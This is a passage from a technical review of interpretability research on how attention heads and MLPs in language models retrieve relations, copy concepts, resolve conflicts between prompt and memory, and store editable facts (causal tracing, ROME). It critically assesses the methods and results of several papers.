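The average is 0.04, so only "pen" and "writing" are above it, and the index is 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75. A head's final score for a relation is its average index over all such cases.

The index compares "writing" only with other words in the prompt. In this example the five tokens together have 20% of the probability, and the other 80% could all belong to "ink". If every p in the table were a thousand times smaller, the index would still be 0.75. A high index therefore doesn't show that a head contributes much to the model's prediction. Direct logit attribution (DLA) would measure that contribution.

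### What the index found in InternLM2-1.8B

Ren and colleagues tested InternLM2-1.8B, which has 24 layers of 16 heads each, on the AGENDA dataset. Each of the dataset's 1,000 test samples pairs a paragraph about research with a graph of the relations the paragraph describes. The study covered three grammatical relations and seven semantic ones.

The grammatical relations link a subject to its verb, a verb to its object, and a modifier to the word it modifies. For the first two, the strongest heads had an index close to 0.3, and for modifiers the index was slightly lower. About ten heads stood out for verbs and their objects, while the link between subjects and verbs was spread over more heads. As a baseline, the researchers always treated the tenth token of the text as the related item, and all heads scored below 0.1.

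That baseline is easy to beat because the tenth token may be a comma or "the", and a head that raises nouns in general would raise a real object more than either. Another noun from the same sentence would have been a fairer comparison.

The semantic relations are "part of", "used for", "feature of", "hyponym of" (a kind of), "compare", "evaluate for" and "conjunction". Their items often have several tokens, so the researchers replaced each item with a capital letter. For example, "We present a CRF model for Event Detection" became "We present a B for C". They also removed the most frequent function words. Between 5 and 15 heads represented each relation. The highest averages ranged from about 0.3 for "evaluate for" and "conjunction" to about 1.0 for "hyponym of".

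The advantage of using letters is that no training text says B is used for C, so the model has to get the connection from the prompt instead of recalling it from its weights. The result is therefore evidence about retrieval from the prompt, with the possible exception that a head could raise "C" after "B" just because it comes next in the alphabet. The index doesn't count words that aren't in the prompt, so it wouldn't detect a head that maps "Colosseum" to "Italy" from memory.

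However, letters are easy to tell apart from ordinary words. In a sentence with two capital letters, a head that raises the logits of all capital letters would split the above-average probability equally between them, so it would score 0.5 for any relation between them, in either direction. Ren and colleagues did find heads with high scores in both directions, which they interpret as the model understanding that the relations are reciprocal. The paper gives the tenth-token baseline only for the grammatical relations. A test with unrelated letters from the same text would distinguish between the two explanations.

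### Which token's vector goes into the index?

The paper describes the index as measuring how far a head raises the related item when it attends to the first one. You would expect the formula to use the vector at the attended token, x_s, as in the earlier sections:

`x_s W_OV W_U`

The printed formula instead uses x_j, the vector at the current token. Unless the current token is itself the attended item, its weight is less than a third, because the attended item's weight is more than 2.2 times as large. The formula would then score a minor or almost absent part of what the head adds. The paper doesn't link to code for the index, so it is unclear whether this is a notation error or what the researchers computed.

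Both versions have trouble with the letters. In "We present a B for C", the vector at "B" can't contain information about the "C" that follows, because the mask blocks attention to later tokens. A head that attends to that "B" therefore can't get the link to "C" from it, unless the pair also appeared earlier in the text. The vector at the current token comes after both letters and could contain their connection, but only if an earlier head put it there.

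The paper defines x as the token embeddings, but a letter's embedding contains nothing about the sentence. An index computed from raw embeddings couldn't reflect a relation between two arbitrary letters, so the experiment probably used the vectors that enter each layer. The patterns differ across relations, which suggests that the heads respond to something in the text, but the index doesn't show whether they take the related item from the token they attend to.

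### When these heads form

Ren and colleagues also trained a model from scratch, with 20 layers of 16 heads, and saved it every 200 steps. Each step covered about 4 million tokens. They wanted to know whether semantic induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning, which they divided into three abilities:

- The model predicts later tokens in a text better than early ones.
- After a few worked examples in the prompt, it answers in the right format, even if the answer is wrong.
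- It also finds the pattern in the examples and gives the right answer.

In one test, the examples had the form "apple, January: 0" and "April, orange: 1", so the label depended on whether the fruit or the month came first. In other tests, the task was to decide whether two words had a certain relation, such as part and whole.

| What changes | When |
|---|---|
| Later tokens become easier to predict | From the start |
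| Some heads begin to copy more | About 200 steps |
| Answers have the right format | 400 to 800 steps, depending on the task |
| Answers to the classification tests improve | Around 1,400 steps with 20 examples |
| Answers about relations improve | From about 2,000 steps |
| The relation index of some heads rises | From the start for some, after 1,000 to 2,000 steps for others |

The researchers infer from the last rows that semantic induction heads play a crucial role in in-context learning. The timing is consistent with this, but much else changes in a network during its first few thousand steps. For example, the copying scores of some heads start to fall at around 1,000 steps, so one could use the same argument to link the later ability to a decline in copying.

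The training curves also use a looser index. Early in training, heads rarely attend to one token strongly enough to pass the 2.2 threshold, so the researchers only required that the first item get the most attention. For the plots of grammatical relations, they selected heads whose index increased, so the plots can't show how many other heads changed at other times or didn't change at all.

The paper reports no ablation of the heads it identified. An experiment could test whether the model needs them by removing those with the highest index and comparing the drop in performance on the pattern tests with the drop from removing random heads. Function-vector heads may also matter. Their outputs carry the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) argue that learning from a few examples depends mostly on these heads, as Feucht,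 Todd and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*.

### Heads that copy a meaning

A head could make related words more likely without storing any relation if it copied the meaning of a whole word and later layers turned that meaning into words. Feucht and colleagues found heads that seem to do this in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They call these concept induction heads, as distinct from token induction heads, which copy one token at a time.

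To tell them apart, the researchers used names that split into several tokens. Take "waxwing", a bird whose name splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The test works like this:

1. Write a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeat the random tokens on a new line and add "w". The repetition tells the model to continue with "ax".
2. Make a second prompt in which other random tokens replace everything before the new line, so that "waxwing" no longer appears.
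3. Take one head's output from the first prompt, at the token just before the final "w", and insert it at the same position in the second prompt.
4. Measure how much the probability of "ax" increases at the next position.

At the position of the inserted output, the next token is "w". A head that copies only the next token would help with "w" but not with "ax", so a head that raises "ax" must carry more of the name. Its score is the average increase over 1,024 subjects from CounterFact:

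`concept score = average of [ P(c₂ with the head's output inserted) − P(c₂ without it) ]`

Here c₂ is the second token of the name. Token induction heads are scored similarly, by how much they raise the next token in a random sequence. The two groups hardly overlap. The concept heads tend to be in the early-to-middle layers, while the token heads are more scattered and more often in late layers.

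The token heads and concept heads also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7B is about to copy "windowpane", the token heads attend to "window", the next token to copy, and the concept heads attend to "ane", the last token of the word. A few heads do both. The concept heads' attention to the last token matches the earlier evidence that a model gathers information about a subject at the last subject token.

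#### What breaks without them

Feucht and colleagues then removed each group of heads while the models completed lists of ten words. Without the concept heads, Llama-2-7B got worse at translating the words into English and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy random tokens. Without the token heads, it could no longer copy random tokens but did well on the other tasks. It could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, since either group alone is enough for this. Results were similar in the other models, although removing the token heads had a less clear effect in Pythia-6.9B.

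With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy. It kept the phrases "opalescent light" and "fiery orb" but rearranged the words around them. In the same situation, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension.

Another experiment shows that the concept heads carry something close to a word's meaning. The researchers took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to answer with the Chinese word for "child". When they inserted the outputs of function-vector heads instead, the model still translated the original word, but into a different language.

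This division resembles the one that Chughtai and colleagues describe for facts, with some heads contributing the subject and others the kind of answer. But the concept heads carry only the meaning of the source word. The Chinese word isn't in the prompt, so it has to come from the model's weights, and these experiments don't show which component supplies it. Some of the heads that score high on the relation index could work the same way. A head that carries all the model's information about "pen" might make "writing" more likely, along with "ink" and "paper", without encoding "used for".

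### When the relation guides the attention

The relation can also determine where a head attends. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built tasks that combine retrieval with recall. In a simple example, the model should complete "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of" with "animal". It has to find in the prompt that Mary has a dog and recall from its weights that a dog is an animal.

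They analysed Vicuna-33B, a model with 60 layers of 52 heads, on eight of these tasks. Testing over 3,000 heads one by one would take too long, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each patch from gradients. The main types of head they found were:

- **Relating heads** attend from one item to another that stands in a certain relation to it, such as from "fruit" to "apple".
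- **Generalised induction heads** go one step further. After "Mary has a dog", such a head attends from "the girl" to "dog", because a girl could be Mary and "dog" is connected to "Mary" by the grammar of the sentence.
- **Predicting heads** attend to the chosen item and supply the answer. One of them might attend to "car" and raise "vehicle".

In the first two types, the relation affects the QK circuit, much like the link between bananas and yellow that Kamath and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Predicting heads are closer to the subject-to-object heads in earlier sections. When they have to recall something, different heads handle different relations. L26H23 supplies a city's country, L25H2 a thing's purpose, and L28H8, L35H8 and L24H6 a thing's category. Another head, L18H13, attends to the chosen item in all three tasks and helps the predicting heads find it.

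The errors suggest that finding the right item is harder than recalling its category. In a sample of wrong answers from GPT-4 Turbo, 79% came from applying a relation to the wrong item, such as answering "fruit" because John has an apple. The figure for Vicuna-33B was 88%. The models rarely failed to recall the category at all.

When Ni and colleagues forced several types of head in Vicuna-33B to attend to the right tokens, the model's accuracy rose to about that of Llama-3-70B, and above it on tasks with negation. Some improvement is unsurprising, because forcing the attention indicates which item to use. A weaker version used attention weights that other heads in the model had already produced. It helped less, and the researchers still needed to know the right item to choose the weights. They left out the predicting heads because these differ between relations, so the interventions don't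 test the heads that turn "car" into "vehicle".

The researchers also found heads whose attention distinguishes true statements from false ones. They tested these heads on a yes-or-no version of the tasks, using 330 questions that Vicuna-33B had answered correctly. Activating the heads for the wrong judgement and disabling those for the right one reduced accuracy from 100% to 60%. Attention heads can therefore affect how the model judges a claim about a relation, even when it doesn't have to name the object.

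### LOCOS: scoring heads by what they add from a passage

Gema and colleagues developed Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), a method for finding heads that retrieve an answer from a long text. It uses the vector at each attended token, which avoids the uncertainty in the relation index. As described in an earlier section, a head can attend to "Eiffel Tower" and raise "Yuki", the name of a character in the same passage. The vector at "Tower" can contain that name if the name appears earlier in the sentence.

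A head might also raise "Yuki" wherever it attends, for example because it favours names in general. LOCOS corrects for this by comparing the relevant passage with the rest of the text. If φ_j is what a head adds to the answer's logit from position j, the passage has n tokens and the whole text has N, the score is

`S = Σ_{j in passage} φ_j − n/(N − n) · Σ_{j elsewhere} φ_j`

averaged over all correct answer tokens. In the paper's illustration, a passage of 12 tokens in a text of 3,000 adds 4.7 to the answer's logit and the other 2,988 tokens add 58.3 in total. An average stretch of 12 tokens elsewhere therefore adds only 0.23, and the score is 4.47. Without the correction, the 58.3 would hide how much the passage matters.

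#### The ablations on Qwen3-8B

Gema and colleagues tested the top heads on NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the question shares few or no words with the passage that answers it. They replaced each head's query with an average query, so that the head attended to roughly the same mix of positions whatever the text contained. Because they left the OV matrices unchanged, the experiment tests whether the model needs these heads to find the right passage.

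They compared LOCOS with two other ways of choosing heads. Token matching, an older method by Wu and colleagues, gives a head credit when its most-attended token is in the passage and is also the token the model generates. An attention-only version of LOCOS keeps the comparison with the rest of the text but uses attention weights in place of logit contributions. The table shows Qwen3-8B's ROUGE-L scores on 800 new questions after the chosen heads were removed. ROUGE-L measures how much the word sequences in the model's answers overlap with those in the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score with no heads removed was 0.401.

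| How the researchers chose the heads | 5 heads removed | 50 heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Attention-only version of LOCOS | – | 0.148 |
| Token matching, on a literal copying task | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Token matching, on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Removing random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. LOCOS finds heads that Qwen3-8B needs for this task, but a version that uses attention weights instead of logit contributions keeps about half of its advantage over the better token-matching list. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version did better than LOCOS. Removing its top 20 heads lowered the score to 0.118, while removing the top 20 from LOCOS left it at 0.369. Across the six models in the paper, using logit contributions made the method more reliable, but did not improve it every time.

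The heads were chosen because they raise the answer, so showing that the answer suffers without them could seem circular. To address this, the researchers removed the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which also raise the answer but mostly from outside the passage, and the model did about as well as with random heads removed. This control is useful, but the ablation may favour the result. It only spreads a head's attention more evenly, which disrupts a head that depends on a single passage more than one that already draws on the whole text.

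The top heads matter outside NoLiMa too. Without them, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, where questions require facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, where the model must track objects as characters move them. The top heads also help with literal copying in five of the six models. On MuSiQue, however, the token-matching heads were more important than the LOCOS heads in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B.

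#### Recall survives

Gema and colleagues tested the models with these heads removed on three tasks that need no long text: naming the country of a city such as Paris, answering popular general-knowledge questions, and adding or subtracting two numbers. Accuracy on these tasks stayed near its original level while retrieval collapsed, so the models don't need the same heads for both. To name the country Paris is in, a model still has to carry information from "Paris" to the end of the prompt, so other heads must do that.

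The recall questions are easy, though, and several heads may be able to answer each of them. The questions also mention only one possible subject, while the tasks by Ni and colleagues require the model to select an item from the prompt before recalling anything about it. A model could have separate heads for simple retrieval and simple recall and still need both groups for tasks like these. It would also help to run the reverse experiment, removing heads like those Elhelo and Geva found for capitals and testing whether the model can still find Yuki in a long text.

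## When the prompt contradicts the remembered fact

A prompt can state a false answer before it asks the question. After "The capital of Poland is London", a model that recalls the fact should answer "Warsaw", while a model that copies from the prompt should answer "London". Recall and copying now favour different tokens, so researchers can measure which heads support which source. The usual score for a head is the difference between its contributions to the two logits:

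`Δ = contribution to the stated answer − contribution to the remembered answer`

A head with a Δ of −1 raises "Warsaw" relative to "London". It could do this by adding 1 to "Warsaw" or by subtracting 1 from "London", but it would be a subject-to-object head only if it added to "Warsaw".

### Reversing one head in Pythia-1.4b

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired 248 countries with the capitals of other countries, which gave 62,992 prompts. They then checked which city each model named in its written answer. Larger Pythia models gave the remembered capital more often, especially for countries that are common in the training text. The models also copied common cities such as Beijing from the prompt less often than rare ones such as Palikir.

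To find the heads involved, the researchers computed Δ on 200 prompts, then tested the most promising heads by multiplying their outputs by a number α. Setting α to 1 leaves a head's output unchanged, setting it to 0 removes the output, and making it negative reverses the output's direction. In Pythia-1.4b, they selected a "memory head", L15H7, and an "in-context head", L19H14.

Without intervention, the model gave the stated city on 26% of prompts and the remembered one on 43%. Setting α to −0.7 for L15H7 raised the share of stated cities to 86.2% and lowered the share of remembered ones to 4%. The other interventions had much smaller effects. Strengthening L15H7 raised the share of remembered answers only to 50%, and strengthening L19H14 raised the share of stated answers by about 12 percentage points.

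Reversing a head is a more drastic change than removing it, so the 86% doesn't show that the model needs L15H7 to recall Warsaw. The result would be the same if the head normally raises "Warsaw", because reversing it would lower "Warsaw", or if it normally lowers "London", because reversing it would make it copy "London".

The intervention also changed how the model phrased its answers. The number that began by repeating "The capital of" and the country's name rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of those 57,440 then named the stated city. Some of the effect may therefore come from the model repeating the prompt's first sentence word for word.

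Yu and colleagues also decomposed the head's OV matrix into its main output directions. Many correspond to places, such as one for "Italy", "Naples" and "pasta" and another for "Greece" and "Athens". They conclude that L15H7 handles geography rather than truth in general. This fits the head's failure on CounterFact, where the same settings made both kinds of answer rarer and invalid answers more common. But the decomposition doesn't determine the sign of each direction, so it can't show whether the head makes place names more or less likely.

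### Two heads in GPT-2 Small

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 Small on 10,000 CounterFact facts on many topics, using prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model ranked the answer stated in the prompt above the remembered one for 96% of the facts.

The researchers used the logit lens to follow both answers through the layers. In early layers, the stated answer is strongest at its own position because the token there is "Google". The remembered answer is strongest at the subject's tokens, where the first MLP raises its average logit from 3.3 to 13.1 in the first sentence. Both answers become prominent at the final position around the middle of the network. The stated answer's logit peaks there at about 30 in layer 10.

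Attention contributes most to the choice between the answer stated in the prompt and the remembered one. At the final position, the attention heads of layer 9 together favour the stated answer by about 1.4 logits, compared with at most 0.75 for any MLP. Heads L7H2, L7H10, L9H6 and L9H9 do much of the copying. L10H7 and L11H10 account for about 70% of the heads' total contribution in favour of the remembered answer. Ablating these two heads reduced the share of remembered answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

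They then multiplied the attention weight from the final position to the stated answer by 5, in those two heads only. The share of remembered answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9b, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%. These effects are large for a change to two or three numbers per prompt. But multiplying by 5 turns a weight of 0.4 into 2, and a softmax can't produce weights above 1, so the experiment shows what the heads can do outside their normal range.

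### Promoting the fact or suppressing the copy

All the influential heads, including the two that favour the remembered answer "Apple", attend strongly to the stated answer "Google". Those two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, favour "Apple" by lowering the logit of "Google" by 1.13 and 1.05 respectively, more than any other heads in the model. Their contributions to the logit of "Apple" are below average for their layers.

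This behaviour isn't specific to false statements. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied L10H7 on ordinary web text and described its main role in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they favour "love".
2. The head's query matches that prediction, so it attends back to the earlier "love".
3. Its OV circuit lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

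The weights support this description. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when L10H7 attends to the token, that token is among the ten it lowers most. For 95.7%, the query produced when the model predicts the token matches that token's key better than any other key.

McDougall and colleagues then replaced everything the head does, apart from copy suppression, with its average output. They compared the damage with that from replacing the head's entire direct contribution:

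`share explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(nothing kept)`

D measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original ones, using the average KL divergence. The result was 76.9%, so copy suppression accounts for most of L10H7's direct effect on the output. None of the three steps requires the model to know who developed the iPhone.

#### What happens when the statement is true?

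Testing a head on true statements as well as false ones can help show whether it corrects false statements or suppresses any copy. Suppose a strengthened head subtracts 5 from the logit of whatever the prompt has stated. If the prompt falsely states "Google", the logits might start at 16 for "Google", 14 for "Apple" and 12 for "the". The head lowers "Google" to 11, so the model writes "Apple", which is correct. If the prompt correctly states "Apple", the logits might start at 16 for "Apple" and 12 for "the". The head lowers "Apple" to 11, so the model writes "the".

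In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced the false answers in the prompts with the true ones. When they strengthened heads L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 Small, the share of correct answers fell below 90% at a factor of 5 and below 70% at a factor of 10. In Pythia-6.9B, it also fell below 70% at a factor of 10, and most of the other answers were "the" or "also". The heads suppress a copied answer whether it is true or false.

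Campregher and colleagues also strengthened random heads from the same layers of GPT-2 Small, using the original prompts. At factors up to 10, the model mostly continued to give the answer stated in the prompt, so changing an arbitrary head doesn't have the same effect. This suggests that scaling didn't simply damage the model.

### Facts that are already in the name

If the two heads only lower "Google", some other component must make the correct answer the next most likely. In many of these prompts, the model can get the correct answer from the subject's name. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reports that cars and computers make up over half of the GPT-2 dataset, with subjects such as "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007". The intervention strengthened attention only to the stated answer, so "Honda", copied from the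 subject's name, could replace that answer as the prediction.

Campregher and colleagues found that the subject contains the correct answer in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts. With the two heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 Small answered 71% of those prompts correctly but only 23% of the others. On 45% of the others, it gave neither the stated answer nor the correct one. The gap was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, where strengthening the heads still raised correct answers from about 30% to 40% on prompts whose subject didn't contain the answer.

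The dataset also included many facts that the model did not recall, although it was meant to exclude them. Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small ranked the correct answer first on just 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts when they left out the false statement. Pythia-6.9B did so on 9,137. After rebuilding the datasets, they reproduced the main results, including that a few specialised heads in both models suppress the stated answer.

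However, when they sorted the original GPT-2 prompts by topic, strengthening the two heads put the correct answer ahead in only three categories: cars, computers, and internet and telecoms. In the others, the answer stated in the prompt usually stayed ahead. (Their paper calls this intervention an ablation, although it multiplies attention by 5.) The effect was even weaker on a second dataset with different topics, but only 228 of its prompts were usable.

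A head's effect also depends on the kind of answer. In Pythia-6.9B, L18H10 and L24H5 push the model towards copying for some kinds of answer and towards the remembered fact for others. Their average Δ over the whole dataset is close to zero, so they would not stand out in a ranking by average. L20H18, one of the three heads that Ortu and colleagues strengthened, matters for locations and languages but much less for organisations. Its main output directions correspond to words for locations and languages.

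This weakens the case that L15H7 in Pythia-1.4b stores capitals. L20H18 also has geographical output directions, and the evidence suggests that it helps the correct answer by suppressing copies.

### How much depends on the wording

A prompt that repeats its first sentence up to the last word strongly favors copying, so Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the second sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" The table shows how many prompts led GPT-2 Small to give each answer. The last column is zero without strengthening because the researchers kept only prompts that produced one of the two answers.

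| Prompt | Correct answer | Stated answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence, two heads strengthened | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question, two heads strengthened | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

Asking a question raised the correct share from 5% to 50%, about as much as strengthening the heads did with the repeated sentence. When the heads were strengthened on the questions, the model gave the answer stated in the prompt 1,996 fewer times, but the correct answer only 593 more times. The other 1,403 prompts ended in a third word, as expected if the heads suppress the stated answer ("Google") without supplying the correct one ("Apple"). The paper's final correct share of 94% leaves out those 1,403 prompts. Including them lowers it to 64%.

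Smaller changes in wording also matter. Using "Review" instead of "Redefine" lowered the share of correct answers on repeated sentences from 5.0% to 1.9%, while "Assess" raised it to 6.4%. Strengthening the heads raised these shares to 31% for "Review" and 49% for "Assess".

Campregher and colleagues varied the sentence structure. When the false statement had the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google" and the second sentence kept its usual form, GPT-2 Small gave 2,186 correct answers out of 10,000, compared with 412 for the original prompts. When both sentences had the "Consider" form, it gave 45. Strengthening the heads helped by widely varying amounts, but it helped in every combination they tried, so the heads' role isn't tied to one sentence pattern.

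Newer models can be even more sensitive to the prompt's wording. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment on capitals with 31 models from four families. Qwen3-14B never favoured the remembered capital with the original question format, but favoured it on 95% of prompts when a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" replaced the question. In Pythia-2.8b, inserting about 128 tokens of text on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers matching the false statement from 29% to 93%. The same text lowered that share in several Qwen3 and Ministral models.

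Fouilhé and colleagues tracked the remembered answer and the prompt's answer by layer, not by head, and found that the two separate clearly only in the second half of the network. Their results still matter for studies of heads, because if the wording can change which answer the model gives, a list of "memory heads" identified with one template may not apply to another.

### Do heads have fixed sides?

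Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, argue that later layers contain separate memory heads and context heads. Their evidence of recall is stronger than the evidence from L10H7. On prompts where GPT-2 XL gave the remembered capital, blocking the final position's attention to the stated city made that answer more likely, while blocking its attention to the country's name in the false statement made it less likely. The final position therefore takes information from the subject that supports the correct answer, as in ordinary recall.

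They then removed heads to steer the models toward either memory or the prompt. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the average share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the share of stated answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

In another of their experiments, the prompt contained a true statement followed by a false one, and GPT-2 XL chose the true answer 97.6% of the time. Attention knockout indicated that the model now copied that answer from the prompt instead of extracting it from the country's name.

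Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, dispute that these heads have fixed roles. They compared a single false sentence with a longer, coherent passage that supports the same false answer. In a Gemma model, removing head 3 in layer 9 raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13 after the single sentence but lowered it by 0.17 after the passage. The effect of removing head 5 in layer 13 reversed in the same way, but the effects of removing the other two heads in their top four did not.

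The effect of removing several heads together was also unpredictable. After the coherent passage, the correct answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the best head raised it to 0.12 and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that removing earlier heads changes the input to later ones, which changes what the later heads do.

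#### Llama 3.1 8B

Dotsinski and colleagues found much less specialisation in Llama 3.1 8B. One head, L27H20, strongly favoured the stated answer, while many heads each slightly favoured the remembered one. Switching off L27H20 or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the remembered answer raised correct answers only from 15% to 22%.

The work may be spread over more heads in this model. That would fit the experiment by Niwa and colleagues, in which most answers changed after they removed the information that about 100 of its heads take from the subject. But the logit lens may also have missed important heads. About half of each answer's final logit appears only in the last layer, and Dotsinski and colleagues could not explain why.

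#### Conflicts within the model's memory

Two facts in the weights can also conflict. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) finds that the heads with the most influence on such conflicts are mostly in the last layers. The exceptions are some heads in the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-2.7B, where the logit lens is unreliable. Steering the models towards one of the facts worked better as the researchers changed more heads, from 1% up to 15%, with diminishing gains. If neither answer appears in the prompt, copy suppression can't explain why a head promotes one over the other, so this kind of conflict could be a cleaner test of recall.

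### Which heads deserve to be called fact heads?

A negative Δ isn't enough to call a head a fact head. L10H7 and L11H10 have the most negative values in GPT-2 Small, but they attend to the stated object instead of the subject and don't promote the correct object. Strengthening them also makes the model less accurate when the prompt is true, though the name "fact head" suggests it would make the model more accurate.

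A head that recalls facts should also pass the earlier checks for subject-to-object heads on prompts that don't state an answer. For L15H7 in Pythia-1.4b, the obvious next experiment is to ask for the capital of Poland without mentioning London. If the head still raises "Warsaw" above other capitals when it attends to "Poland", it maps a subject to an object. If it stops contributing when the false statement is removed, it was probably suppressing "London".

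## Where facts are stored and where they are read out

The question of where a model stores a fact combines four questions that need different experiments. For the Colosseum, they are:

1. Which weights link the Colosseum to Italy?
2. At which position and layer does a vector first encode "Italy"?
3. Which components carry that information to the final position?
4. Which weights could someone change to make the model answer "France"?

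A model can store a fact in one place, read it out in another, and be editable in a third. For example, an early MLP might hold the link between subject and object and add "Italy" to the vector at the last subject token. A later head might carry "Italy" to the token "of", and an edit to some other layer might still change the answer to "France". Most of the experiments in earlier sections change vectors during a run. A vector depends on all the weights before it, so these experiments give only indirect evidence about which weights hold a fact.

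### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find the internal vectors that matter most for a fact. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should complete with "Seattle", it works like this:

1. Run the model normally and save the vector at every position and layer.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so that "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
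3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one of the saved vectors. Let the later layers recompute and see how far "Seattle" recovers.

`indirect effect = P(object | noise, one vector restored) − P(object | noise)`

This is a denoising patch in which the second prompt is a noise-damaged copy of the first. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the object's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the last subject token after layer 15 (of 48) recovered 8.7 points. Restoring late vectors at the final position also helped, as expected, since the prediction comes from there.

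The researchers then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the final position.

In another test, they froze the MLP outputs at the last subject token in their noisy state before restoring a vector there. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers mostly kept it. Freezing the attention outputs didn't cause this loss. A restored early vector therefore helps only if later MLPs can process it. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up, found that early attention at the last subject token had a strong effect in GPT-J, perhaps because those layers assemble the name from its parts. Freezing attention there didn't change the overall pattern either.

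Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs add facts about the subject to a vector that identifies it, and that attention in higher layers then copies those facts to the final position. The evidence is good for which token position matters and for the importance of the MLPs, but weaker for what the MLPs add, because the noise removes the subject's identity along with every fact about it. A vector that encoded only "this is the Space Needle" would also restore the answer "Seattle" if a later head stored the link between the two. The claim that the MLPs add facts therefore depends partly on the evidence for enrichment in an earlier section.

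### Editing a fact with ROME

To test their conclusion on the weights, Meng and colleagues built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one fact by changing one matrix. They treat the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a memory. The neuron activations k that enter the matrix are the key, and the output kW is the value stored under that key. An edit has three steps:

1. Compute the key k\* for the subject by averaging the activations at its last token over texts with different openings.
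2. Search for an output v\* that makes the model predict the new object, without much change to what it predicts after "The Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that k\* produces v\*.

With vectors written as rows, the edited matrix gives this output for any key k:

`kW + c(k) · (v* − k*W)`, where `c(k) = (k C⁻¹ k*ᵀ) / (k* C⁻¹ k*ᵀ)`

For the edited subject, c is 1 and the output is exactly v\*. For another subject with a c of 0.1, the output moves by a tenth of the full change. The matrix C describes how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it reduces interference with the other associations in W.

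The researchers made 7,500 edits from CounterFact in layer 18 of GPT-2 XL. The new object became more probable than the old one on almost 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of their paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, where the old object is still correct, the old object was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Some edits also changed what the model wrote about related facts. After an edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model wrote that the tower was opposite St Peter's Basilica.

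Edits generalised best at the last subject token in the middle layers, where tracing had also found large average effects. The researchers took this to confirm that the MLPs there store the facts.

### Tracing doesn't show where to edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing with editing for individual facts instead of averages, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Methods like ROME usually edit layers 4 to 9 of that model, but for many facts the tracing effect was largest elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing a layer should work better for the facts that tracing places there.

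They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new object's probability it achieved:

`rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)`

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51, for example, scores 0.5. At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

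One reason for caution is that ROME almost always succeeded, which left little variation within most layers for tracing to explain. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most consistently in an artificial task that copied the tracing set-up, where the edit had to make the model give the true object despite noise on the subject.

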